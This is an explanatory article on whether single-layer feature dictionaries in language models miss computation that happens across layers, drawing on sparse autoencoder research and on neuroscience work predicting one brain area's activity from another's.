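# Whether cross-layer prediction reveals computation that single-layer feature dictionaries cannot capture

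## What does a feature dictionary record about one layer of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which result from training and have no meanings assigned by engineers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these numbers to try to explain how a model arrives at its output. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a large catalogue of patterns in the numbers. Ideally, each pattern stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as "this is French".

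Researchers usually build such a catalogue for one layer of the model at a time. But a model has many layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer computes on the results of the layers before it. Researchers don't yet know whether a set of one-layer catalogues captures this computation, which matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's goals or intentions by looking at its internals.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

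Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token that could come next.

Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The usual description of how they fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. An attention head moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the model has to predict "are" at the position of "cabinet", and a head can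 bring over the information that "keys" is plural. The MLP works at a single position: it multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (its neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the arrangement in one line:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

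Here xₗ is the stream that layer l receives, Fₗ(xₗ) is what the layer computes from it, and xₗ₊₁ is the stream that the next layer receives. Attention makes Fₗ also depend on the stream at earlier positions. An activation is the stream's vector at one layer and one position.

Because the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and every layer output so far. Layer 3's output is still there at layer 30, which can read it directly, unless a layer in between has written its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. An activation halfway through the model therefore mixes information that the next layer uses, information that a much later layer uses, and possibly information left over from finished computation.

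Each attention head uses only a small part of this space. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions its output can take. For example, a map that computes two weighted sums of 1,000 input numbers and builds all 1,000 of its outputs from those sums has rank 2. A 64-dimensional head likewise carries information through a map of rank 64 at most, and two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream, or subspaces, without interacting.

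*mHC-SSM* (2026) describes residual connections as ubiquitous in current language models, but a newer design, hyper-connections, replaces the single stream at each position with several parallel ones, with learned mixing between them. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and, as Peng and colleagues point out, do not transfer directly to this design.

### More features than dimensions

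A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, so their outputs have to share those dimensions.

Single neurons make poor units for understanding a model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly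 at right angles. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature then looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. This interference is small when each feature is rarely active, since few are active together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small artificial networks. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. The number of features a network can store this way is limited. In a similar experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions kept 22 and dropped the 10 least important.

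*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, projecting the resulting vector onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the features exactly. If all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this case from one with no active features. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires both a nonlinear step and sparsity.

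It is less certain how far trained language models follow the toy picture, and the toy-model paper itself called it "very unclear" what to generalise. Feature dictionaries are nonetheless designed as they are because of that picture.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. It cannot list features that outnumber them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from one place in the model, and it has two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a code:

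f = ReLU(E x + a)

The activation x has n numbers. E is a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much larger than n, and a is a list of m constants. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The code f has m numbers, one per feature, and most of them should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = D f + b

D is a matrix with m columns, b is a list of n constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the dictionary: each one is a direction in activation space, and the matching number in f gives how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

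L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in f, and researchers choose the constant λ to set how much sparsity counts against accuracy. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises the number of active features, ‖f‖₀, instead of this sum. Other variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

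Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection that covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries have up to about a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model may or may not have. Most writers use "feature" for both, which is occasionally misleading.

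Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions of length 1, and an activation contains the first with value 3 and the second with value 1. With the penalty on the number of active features, a code that uses both reconstructs the activation exactly and has a loss of 2λ. A code that leaves out the second has an error of 1 and a total loss of 1 + λ. When λ is above 1, leaving out the second feature gives the lower loss, so the code doesn't record it. This is true even if a later layer uses that feature, because the loss is computed only from the activation, code and reconstruction at a single layer.

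Bricken and colleagues deliberately made "no use of the downstream effects" of a feature in training. They saw this as an advantage because those effects could then serve as an independent check on the features found. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats the autoencoder as one case of a general scheme in which a sparse code predicts some target vector. An autoencoder's target is its own input, a transcoder's is a component's output, and a crosscoder's is several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained a few of their dictionaries further, with an added term that compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction in place. That term depends on later layers, but only through their combined effect on the final output.

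### What the scores measure

To judge a dictionary, researchers mostly ask how much of the activations' variance it accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If some number inside the model takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs, its mean is 5 and its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Linear regression predicts such a number as a weighted sum of other numbers plus a constant, with the weights that make the average squared error smallest. Say an earlier number s is 0 on the first two inputs and 1 on the last two. The best line is 3 + 4s, which predicts 3, 3, 7 and 7 and misses by 1 every time. R² is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for:

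R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance)

In the example, R² is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. For a dictionary, the prediction is the reconstruction x̂.

A dictionary can explain nearly all the variance in a layer's activations while missing much of the variance outside one dominant direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few enormous activation values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost exactly, the overall score understates the error in the remaining variance by a factor of 1/(1 − w), which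 was about 890 for Qwen.

Explained variance doesn't show whether the missing third matters to the model, because variance measures size. He et al. note this limitation, so they also replaced the real activation with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Allowing more active features hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the predictions. A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. In an experiment by Braun et al., described by Shi et al., an ordinary dictionary had 593 features near one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. A dictionary trained on the model's output had two features there.

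A dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations well and still have the wrong directions. Tang and colleagues show that when a dictionary has more entries than there are true features, many different solutions reach zero loss, and some of them contain no true features. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, two common kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the directions.

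### Probes and ablations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read one chosen property from activations. To test whether a layer distinguishes French from other languages, a researcher could label sentences by language, fit a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to the labels, and try it on new sentences. Probes can show that a layer contains information that is missing from its dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied a transformer trained on records of chess games. Linear probes identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

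However, a probe can score well on something the network hasn't learned. In the same study, probes scored 0.89 on castling rights in a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number. A linear probe can also miss information that is present. For example, a single number can hold two rare features, one as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear readout gets an R² above ½ for either feature, while a readout with a ReLU gets about 0.99 if each occurs independently on one input in a hundred.

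An ablation tests whether a model uses a component or direction, rather than just whether it is present. Researchers remove it, often by setting it to zero, and measure how the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues removed a single neuron that responds to French text from each of two models. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Only the smaller model depended much on its French neuron.

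Ablation needs more care when applied to dictionary features. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 dictionaries by the damage from removing each one, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained the dictionary from a different random start. Several features had together reconstructed the one dominant direction while their other components cancelled out, so removing one feature meant those components no longer cancelled. Much of the features' apparent importance therefore came from the dictionary rather than from GPT-2.

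Shi and colleagues sort claims about features by strength. The weakest is that some decoder can read a property from the activations. Stronger claims are that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour, and that changing a feature changes behaviour along the expected route. The strongest is that a feature-based explanation predicts results it was not fitted to. The loss of a single-layer dictionary is direct evidence only of how well the activations can be reconstructed, so the stronger claims need further experiments. Neuroscientists have found that the part of one brain area's activity that predicts another's (a "communication subspace") can be small and distinct from the first area's largest fluctuations. If transformer layers are similar, even a perfect inventory of each layer's features would not show which ones later layers use, or how they use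 them.

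## In what sense could a single-layer dictionary miss a computation?

There is a strong argument that one layer can't miss anything. The later layers of a transformer have no input except the residual stream. Given only the stream at layer 10 for every token position, the rest of the model would still produce exactly the same output. The activations at layer 10 therefore contain all the information that the later layers use, so none of it exists only "between" layers.

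Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, state the argument formally. For any layer l and any prompt of t tokens, the model's next-token probabilities are a fixed function of the t residual-stream vectors at that layer. Attention and the MLP at layer l take only those vectors as input, and their weights don't change after training, so the vectors at layer l determine those at layer l + 1, and so on to the output. Qasim and colleagues also checked this by copying the vectors from a run on one task into a run on another. At every layer, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the run the vectors came from.

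The argument is correct but proves less than it seems to, because it also applies to layer 0, where the residual stream holds only the token vectors. The text of the prompt is therefore "sufficient" in the same sense as the activations at layer 10, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

A model's final activations also preserve information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last token, so that vector identifies the whole prompt. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and ordinary gradient descent. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions. In billions of comparisons across six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with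 the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions by trying tokens at each position until the activations match.

In principle, then, the prompt, layer 10 and layer 30 all hold the same information, but it is easier to read in some layers than in others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate state contains the data, but an observer without the key could learn almost nothing about the calculation from a list of the patterns in those states. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason networks tend to use simpler formats. Still, a feature dictionary describes a layer only partially, and there are several ways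 it can miss something that the full state determines.

### The same dictionaries, different computations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. These mechanisms consist of the weights and nonlinear functions that turn one layer's activations into the next's.

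Suppose an earlier layer holds two independent bits, a and b, each 1 with probability ½, and a later layer holds one bit, c. The table shows three ways the layers in between could produce c, and how well a linear regression on a and b predicts c in each case.

| a | b | c copies a | c is a XOR b | c is a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
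| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **R² of the best linear prediction** | | 1 | 0 | ⅔ |

A feature c in a later layer could be a copy of one of two earlier features, a and b, or it could be their XOR, active when exactly one of them is active. In both cases, a dictionary for the earlier layer contains a and b, and a dictionary for the later layer contains c, which is active half the time. Because the dictionaries are identical, a researcher has to look at both layers on the same inputs to tell the two computations apart.

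Linear prediction is perfect when the model copies. It fails completely with XOR because c is 1 half the time whatever the value of a or b alone, so the best linear prediction is the constant ½. With AND, the best linear prediction is a/2 + b/2 − ¼, which is off by ¼ on every input. The mean squared error is therefore 1/16 and the variance of c is 3/16, so R² is 1 − ⅓, or ⅔.

Successful linear prediction can therefore mean that the model just copied something, which is the default in a residual stream because layers only add to it. A failed prediction can indicate where the model computed something new. But the AND example shows that a computation can also leave most of the variance linearly predictable, so no value of R² separates copying from computing.

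A low score may also occur because some of the input came from another token position or because the later number contains noise. Fitting a nonlinear predictor helps to distinguish these causes from a nonlinear computation on a and b. The expression ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a XOR b on all four inputs, so a network with two neurons can predict c perfectly. No predictor using only a and b could do so if c also depended on something else.

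Even a perfect predictor doesn't show the direction of the computation. If the later layer contained all three bits a, b and c, with c = a XOR b, each would be the XOR of the other two, so the activations there wouldn't show which one the model had computed. Changing b in the earlier layer and checking whether c changes would show whether the model computed c from b.

Conversely, two networks can compute the same function but have different dictionaries. Lampinen and colleagues note that a network can represent XOR in several ways that no transformation fully converts into one another. For example, one network might compute "a but not b" and "b but not a" and add them, while another might compute "a or b" and subtract "a and b". The first network's intermediate features are both 0 whenever the bits are equal, so they have the same values for 0, 0 as for 1, 1. The second network's features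 have different values for those two inputs, but the same values for 0, 1 as for 1, 0.

According to *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026), a dictionary captures the step to the next layer only if each feature's value one layer later is a weighted sum of the current features, plus whatever comes in from other positions. The dictionary with only a and b fails this test for XOR, but would pass if it also contained the product ab, since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. However, a and b already reconstruct the earlier layer perfectly, and a sparse autoencoder's loss does not depend on how well its features predict c.

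One response is to train a transcoder instead, because its loss depends on how the model turns a component's input into its output. But a transcoder may still not learn the right features. Tang and colleagues showed that a dictionary can reach zero loss without finding any true feature, and their result applies to transcoders and crosscoders too.

### Small directions that later layers amplify

Reconstruction and prediction can favour different directions even when the relation between two layers is linear. Suppose an earlier layer has two independent dimensions, u with variance 100 and v with variance 1. A number t in a later layer is v plus independent noise of variance 0.25, so the variance of t is 1.25. Now suppose a summary of the earlier layer may keep only one dimension:

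- Keeping u retains 100/101 of the earlier layer's variance, or 99%, and predicts t with an R² of 0.
- Keeping v retains 1% of the variance and predicts t with an R² of 1/1.25, or 0.8.

Suppose a layer's activations vary more along direction u than along direction v, but a later layer ignores u and multiplies v by ten. If only one direction can be kept, principal component analysis keeps u because it has more variance. Reduced-rank regression, which neuroscientists use to relate connected brain areas, keeps v because it chooses dimensions by how well they predict the target, in this case the later layer's activations. A sparse dictionary has room for both directions, but its sparsity penalty can still make it leave out v.

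A trained network can represent two equally necessary features with very different amounts of variance. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Both answers have the same role in the last layer before the output, since the output is a linear readout of each. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

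Networks learn easy features first, which partly explains the gap, and training on the hard question first narrowed it. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), raises a concern for neuroscience. If brains have the same bias, the most complex and interesting signals may be in low-variance components that regressions tend to neglect.

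This is a problem for cross-layer prediction as well as for dictionaries. An R² for a whole later layer mostly reflects that layer's high-variance directions, so a predictor can score well and still miss a low-variance direction that matters. Weighting every direction equally isn't a good solution either, because in the small network all but two dimensions of the last layer have no effect on the output, and many of them are noise. To find out whether a low-variance direction matters, researchers need to change it and see what happens.

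In a more general mathematical result, Dhor and Chen treat a model's depth as time and describe the step from one layer to the next with a matrix that acts on functions of the residual stream. Each step only rescales the eigenvectors of this matrix, so they carry information through the layers in a simple way. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvectors can't all coincide with the directions of greatest variance unless they are perpendicular to one another. The condition number, a standard measure of how far eigenvectors are from perpendicular, is 1 when they are exactly perpendicular. Dhor and Chen measured values between about 10 and 100.

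The theorem doesn't show that variance is a poor guide in practice, and the accompanying experiment suggests that it can be a good one. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". High-variance directions predicted the effects of ablations on this task better than the eigenvectors did, although the eigenvectors beat random directions. The lead of high-variance directions over the eigenvectors shrank by a factor of 4.1 as the distance between layers grew, as the theory predicts. So variance may be a better guide to what the next few layers use than to what much later layers use, but the experiment covered only one task.

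### Other positions, erased content and repeated features

Sparse autoencoders usually work on one token position at a time. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", a dictionary applied at "cabinet" can't record that the subject is plural until an attention head has moved that information there. A dictionary applied at "keys" can record it, but doesn't show that it will later affect the prediction at "cabinet". The sufficiency argument therefore needs the layer's full state, which includes every position. Dhor and Chen follow a single position and treat everything that attention brings in as an outside input. Anyone who predicts a later activation from the same position alone also leaves out the other positions, and may mistake information moved by attention for a new computation.

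A feature can also be erased before the layer under study. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature, layer 8 uses it, and layer 9 cancels it by writing its negative. A dictionary at layer 12 may contain the result of the computation but won't contain the feature. The feature isn't strictly lost, because according to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the prompt is almost surely still recoverable from layer 12. A researcher could reconstruct the prompt, rerun the model and look at layer 5, but that means examining another layer, and using a dictionary at layer 5 would be much easier.

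Training a dictionary at every layer solves that problem but creates another. A feature that stays in the residual stream from layer 5 to layer 25 can turn up in 21 dictionaries, each of which has learned it separately. Nothing in the dictionaries shows that these are the same feature. A diagram of the model could then show a chain of 21 steps even though the model wrote the feature to the stream only once.

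In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this repetition. They chose several layers of a model and used linear regression to predict each one from the chosen layer before it. They then trained each dictionary only on the part of the activation that the regression did not predict, and added the prediction back to rebuild the full activation.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia, the new dictionaries explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary ones. But the model predicted text better with the new dictionaries' reconstructions than with the ordinary ones, as long as each dictionary received the model's normal activations. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the new dictionaries also did better when each reconstruction affected the next dictionary's input, raising the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary dictionaries.

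This fits the idea that ordinary dictionaries spend capacity on content that the model is only carrying forward. However, the new reconstructions also use the codes from earlier layers, which may explain some of the improvement. Ordinary dictionaries still did better in Pythia when few features were active and the replacements affected one another. They also usually did better in a test of removing a misleading cue from the activations without damaging useful information, which suggests that linearly predictable content is sometimes useful.

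### What the reconstruction error contains

Most of these gaps would remain even if a dictionary reconstructed its layer perfectly, but real dictionaries also leave an error vector x − x̂, which can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features each from Gemma Scope, an open collection for the Gemma 2 models. On the paper's prompts, they left from 6% (at layer 0) to 53% (at layer 22) of the variance unexplained in a 26-layer model.

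A dictionary's reconstruction error affects the model's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an experiment by Gao et al., who replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. Marks et al., whose work Shi and colleagues review, kept the error as a separate term when they used dictionaries to trace how a model performs a task. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

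The dictionary's error is part of the layer's own activation, and a better method might find the missing structure without using any other layer, so none of this is evidence of something hidden between layers.

The most detailed study of what the error contains is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activation. The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length. The error is therefore far from random, and Engels and colleagues infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. But Shi and colleagues point out that the R² for the error vector is an average over coordinates, which isn't the same as the share of the total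 error that the regression explains.

The regression splits the error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation and a remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. They suspected that the predictable part contains ordinary features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that the remainder contains fewer of them. To test this, they trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary for the predictable part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the remainder left about 59%. The features from the remainder were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, so the two parts may not be as distinct as their names suggest. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

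Larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't seem to remove it. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one 64 times larger leaves about 22%. No dictionary, however large, would get below 18.6%. This floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone measured, and there is no proof that it exists. It also applies to a fixed level of sparsity, and allowing more features to be active at once lowers the error.

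Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced only the predictable part of the error. The nonlinear part stayed about the same there, though it fell somewhat at some other layers. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Searching for the best code for each activation, while keeping the dictionary's directions fixed, reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

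One possible explanation is that activations contain a dense component, spread over so many directions that no small set of features can describe it. Gao et al. compared dictionaries for GPT-2 activations with dictionaries for random noise of the same dimension. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of features would cut the error by about 16% for GPT-2 and only 3% for noise, ignoring any constant floor in the error. If part of an activation resembles noise in this respect, larger dictionaries will do little to capture it. A large enough dictionary could have one entry for every activation in the data, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, but it would only list examples and wouldn't help us understand the model.

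Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of dictionaries for the components that feed into that layer, including the attention heads and MLP of layer 19. Each dictionary's outputs explained 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. These outputs therefore account for some of what the layer-20 dictionary misses, but most of the error remained unexplained in this test.

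## What has predicting one brain area from another shown?

Neuroscientists have a problem much like relating two layers' dictionaries. They can record from many neurons in two connected brain areas at once, but describing each area separately doesn't show what passes between them. Several groups have therefore predicted a target area's activity from a source area's, and looked at which part of the source activity the prediction uses.

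Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Counting the spikes of 100 neurons over a tenth of a second gives a vector of 100 numbers, and a direction in this 100-dimensional space is a pattern of activity across the neurons. The dimensions of the source area's activity that help predict activity in the target area make up the communication subspace, and the other dimensions are called private.

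A private dimension is a pattern across source neurons, so it can involve neurons that help predict the target's activity. Suppose two source neurons have spike counts x₁ and x₂, and the best prediction of a target neuron's count is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, the prediction stays the same, so that pattern is private. A second target neuron whose best prediction is 2x₁ + 2x₂ would not enlarge the communication subspace, because its prediction depends on the same sum. A second target neuron whose best prediction is x₁ − x₂ would add a dimension, leaving these two source neurons with no private dimension.

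### How reduced-rank regression works

Researchers usually find these dimensions with reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a limit, r, on the number of source dimensions the predictions can use. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, describe the calculation in three steps. The matrix X holds the source area's activity, with a row for each time bin and a column for each neuron, and Y holds the target area's activity in the same form. Researchers normally subtract each neuron's mean first.

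1. Fit an ordinary linear regression from the source neurons to each target neuron. The weights are Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and the predictions are Ŷ = XŴ.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the predictions Ŷ, and put the first r components in the columns of a matrix V.
3. Project the weights onto those components, which gives ŴVVᵀ.

The r columns of the matrix ŴV are the predictive dimensions, and each is a set of weights on the source neurons. A pattern of source activity at right angles to all of them does not affect the predictions.

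No other weights of rank r have a smaller squared error on the same data. For any weights B,

‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

The first term on the right is the error of the ordinary regression. It doesn't depend on B, so we only need to minimize the second term. Principal component analysis does this by finding the best rank-r approximation to Ŷ.

Other methods can pick out different dimensions from the same data. In the example below, four source dimensions vary independently, and each affects a separate dimension of the target, which also contains independent noise. Each source dimension predicts an amount of target variance equal to its own variance times the square of its weight.

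| Source dimension | Variance in source | Weight | Predicted variance in target | Noise variance in target | R² for that target dimension | Method that picks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | Principal component regression |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | Low-rank approximation of the weights |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | Reduced-rank regression |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Canonical correlation analysis |

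Principal component regression ranks the source dimensions by variance before predicting, so it starts with A. That is the same mistake as keeping a large direction that the later layer ignores. Another approach finds the best low-rank approximation to the ordinary regression weights, and it starts with B. Wu and Pillow warn that it is natural to confuse this approach with reduced-rank regression. The two agree when the source varies equally in every direction, but otherwise they can differ, as they do here.

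Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each area, with the highest correlation. It starts with D, where the correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89, although D predicts only 1 of the 45.25 units of variance in the target. Reduced-rank regression starts with C, which predicts 9 of those units, so it still favours high variance, but in the target instead of the source. If researchers first rescale the target so that all its directions have equal variance, the two methods give equivalent solutions.

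Researchers choose r by cross-validation. They might split the recording into ten parts, fit the weights to nine, measure R² on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. As r increases, R² usually rises to a peak and then falls, because the extra dimensions fit noise in the training data. Researchers can then choose the rank at the peak or the smallest rank with an R² within one standard error of the peak, which is often lower.

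Limiting the rank also makes the regression easier to fit. Predicting 37 neurons from 111 takes 4,107 weights without the limit, but a map of rank 4 has only 576 free parameters. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) gives this reduction as a reason for using the method on large recordings.

### Recordings from V1 and V2

The best-known experiment compared V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, with V2, which receives much of its input from V1. João Semedo and colleagues published the results in *Neuron* in 2019. Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), gives a detailed account.

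The recordings came from three anaesthetised macaques. An array of 96 electrodes recorded from V1 while movable electrodes recorded from the layers of V2 that receive input. A screen showed drifting stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each. Semedo divided one second of each presentation into 100-millisecond bins, which gave 4,000 bins per orientation. Five recording sessions with eight orientations each gave 40 data sets.

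Two areas that respond to the same stimulus have correlated activity even if no signals pass between them. Semedo therefore subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus at each moment and tried to predict only the remaining trial-to-trial fluctuations.

For comparison, Semedo set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target. This group had as many neurons as the V2 target (22 on average) and similar firing rates. The rest of the V1 neurons were the source for both targets.

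The source predicted both targets about equally well (average R² was 0.152 for V2 and 0.129 for the V1 target). These values are low partly because spike counts are noisy and partly because the electrodes record only a small sample of the neurons. In one of Semedo's simulations, 10,000 source neurons determined the target exactly, but a regression on 100 of them had an R² of only 0.10. Neither problem arises in transformers, because researchers can record every activation in a layer exactly.

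However, predicting V2 took fewer source dimensions than predicting the V1 target, an average of 2.2 compared with 3.5 by the one-standard-error rule. Semedo also used factor analysis to estimate how many dimensions of fluctuation the neurons in each target shared, and found 5.0 for V2 and 3.7 for the V1 target, so simpler activity in V2 doesn't explain the difference. Predicting the V1 target took about as many dimensions as its neurons shared, while predicting V2 took fewer than half the number its neurons shared.

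### The largest fluctuations and the most predictive ones

Semedo then tested whether V2 just follows the largest fluctuations in V1. Factor analysis identified the dimensions of the source with the largest shared fluctuations, and a regression used only those to predict each target. The regression predicted the V1 target nearly as well as one using the same number of predictive dimensions, but it predicted the V2 target less well and needed more dimensions to reach the same accuracy.

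Another test removed some dimensions from the source activity before prediction. The table shows how much of the original predictive performance remained.

| Removed from the source | Left when predicting V2 | Left when predicting the V1 target |
|---|---|---|
| All the dimensions that predict V2 | About 0 | 31% |
| The same number of dimensions, chosen to predict the V1 target | 24% | 6% |

The two rows clearly differ, so V2 and the V1 target don't depend on all the same source dimensions. V1 therefore contains fluctuations that its own neurons share but that don't help to predict V2. But removing the dimensions chosen for the V1 target also eliminated about three quarters of the ability to predict V2. The two sets of dimensions are therefore far from separate, and "distinct from the largest fluctuations" describes a difference of degree.

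Little work has been done on quantifying this difference, so Wu and Pillow propose a measure of it. It compares the variance that the fitted weights predict with the most and the least they could predict if rotated relative to the source's principal components. A score of 1 means the strongest weights fall on the largest fluctuations, and 0 means they fall on the smallest. In the example with dimensions A to D, the weights predict 15 units of variance out of a possible range of 15 to about 410, so the score is 0.

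Only some V1 neurons send connections to V2, but a simulation by Semedo suggests that this does not explain the small number of dimensions. The simulation had 10,000 source neurons and 30 target neurons. The regression found 15.6 dimensions when only 5% of the source neurons had connections to the target, compared with 15.2 when all of them did. Unconnected neurons still helped the prediction because their activity varied together with that of connected ones. The number fell to 4.6 only when the simulated weights were combinations of five basic patterns.

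The result also held for recordings from one anaesthetised monkey shown a natural film. In two awake monkeys doing a visual task, predicting V4 (a later visual area) from V1 took 0.66 dimensions on average, and predicting other V1 neurons took 1.04. The difference is in the same direction, but averages this low mean the regression often found one dimension or none, so this is weaker evidence.

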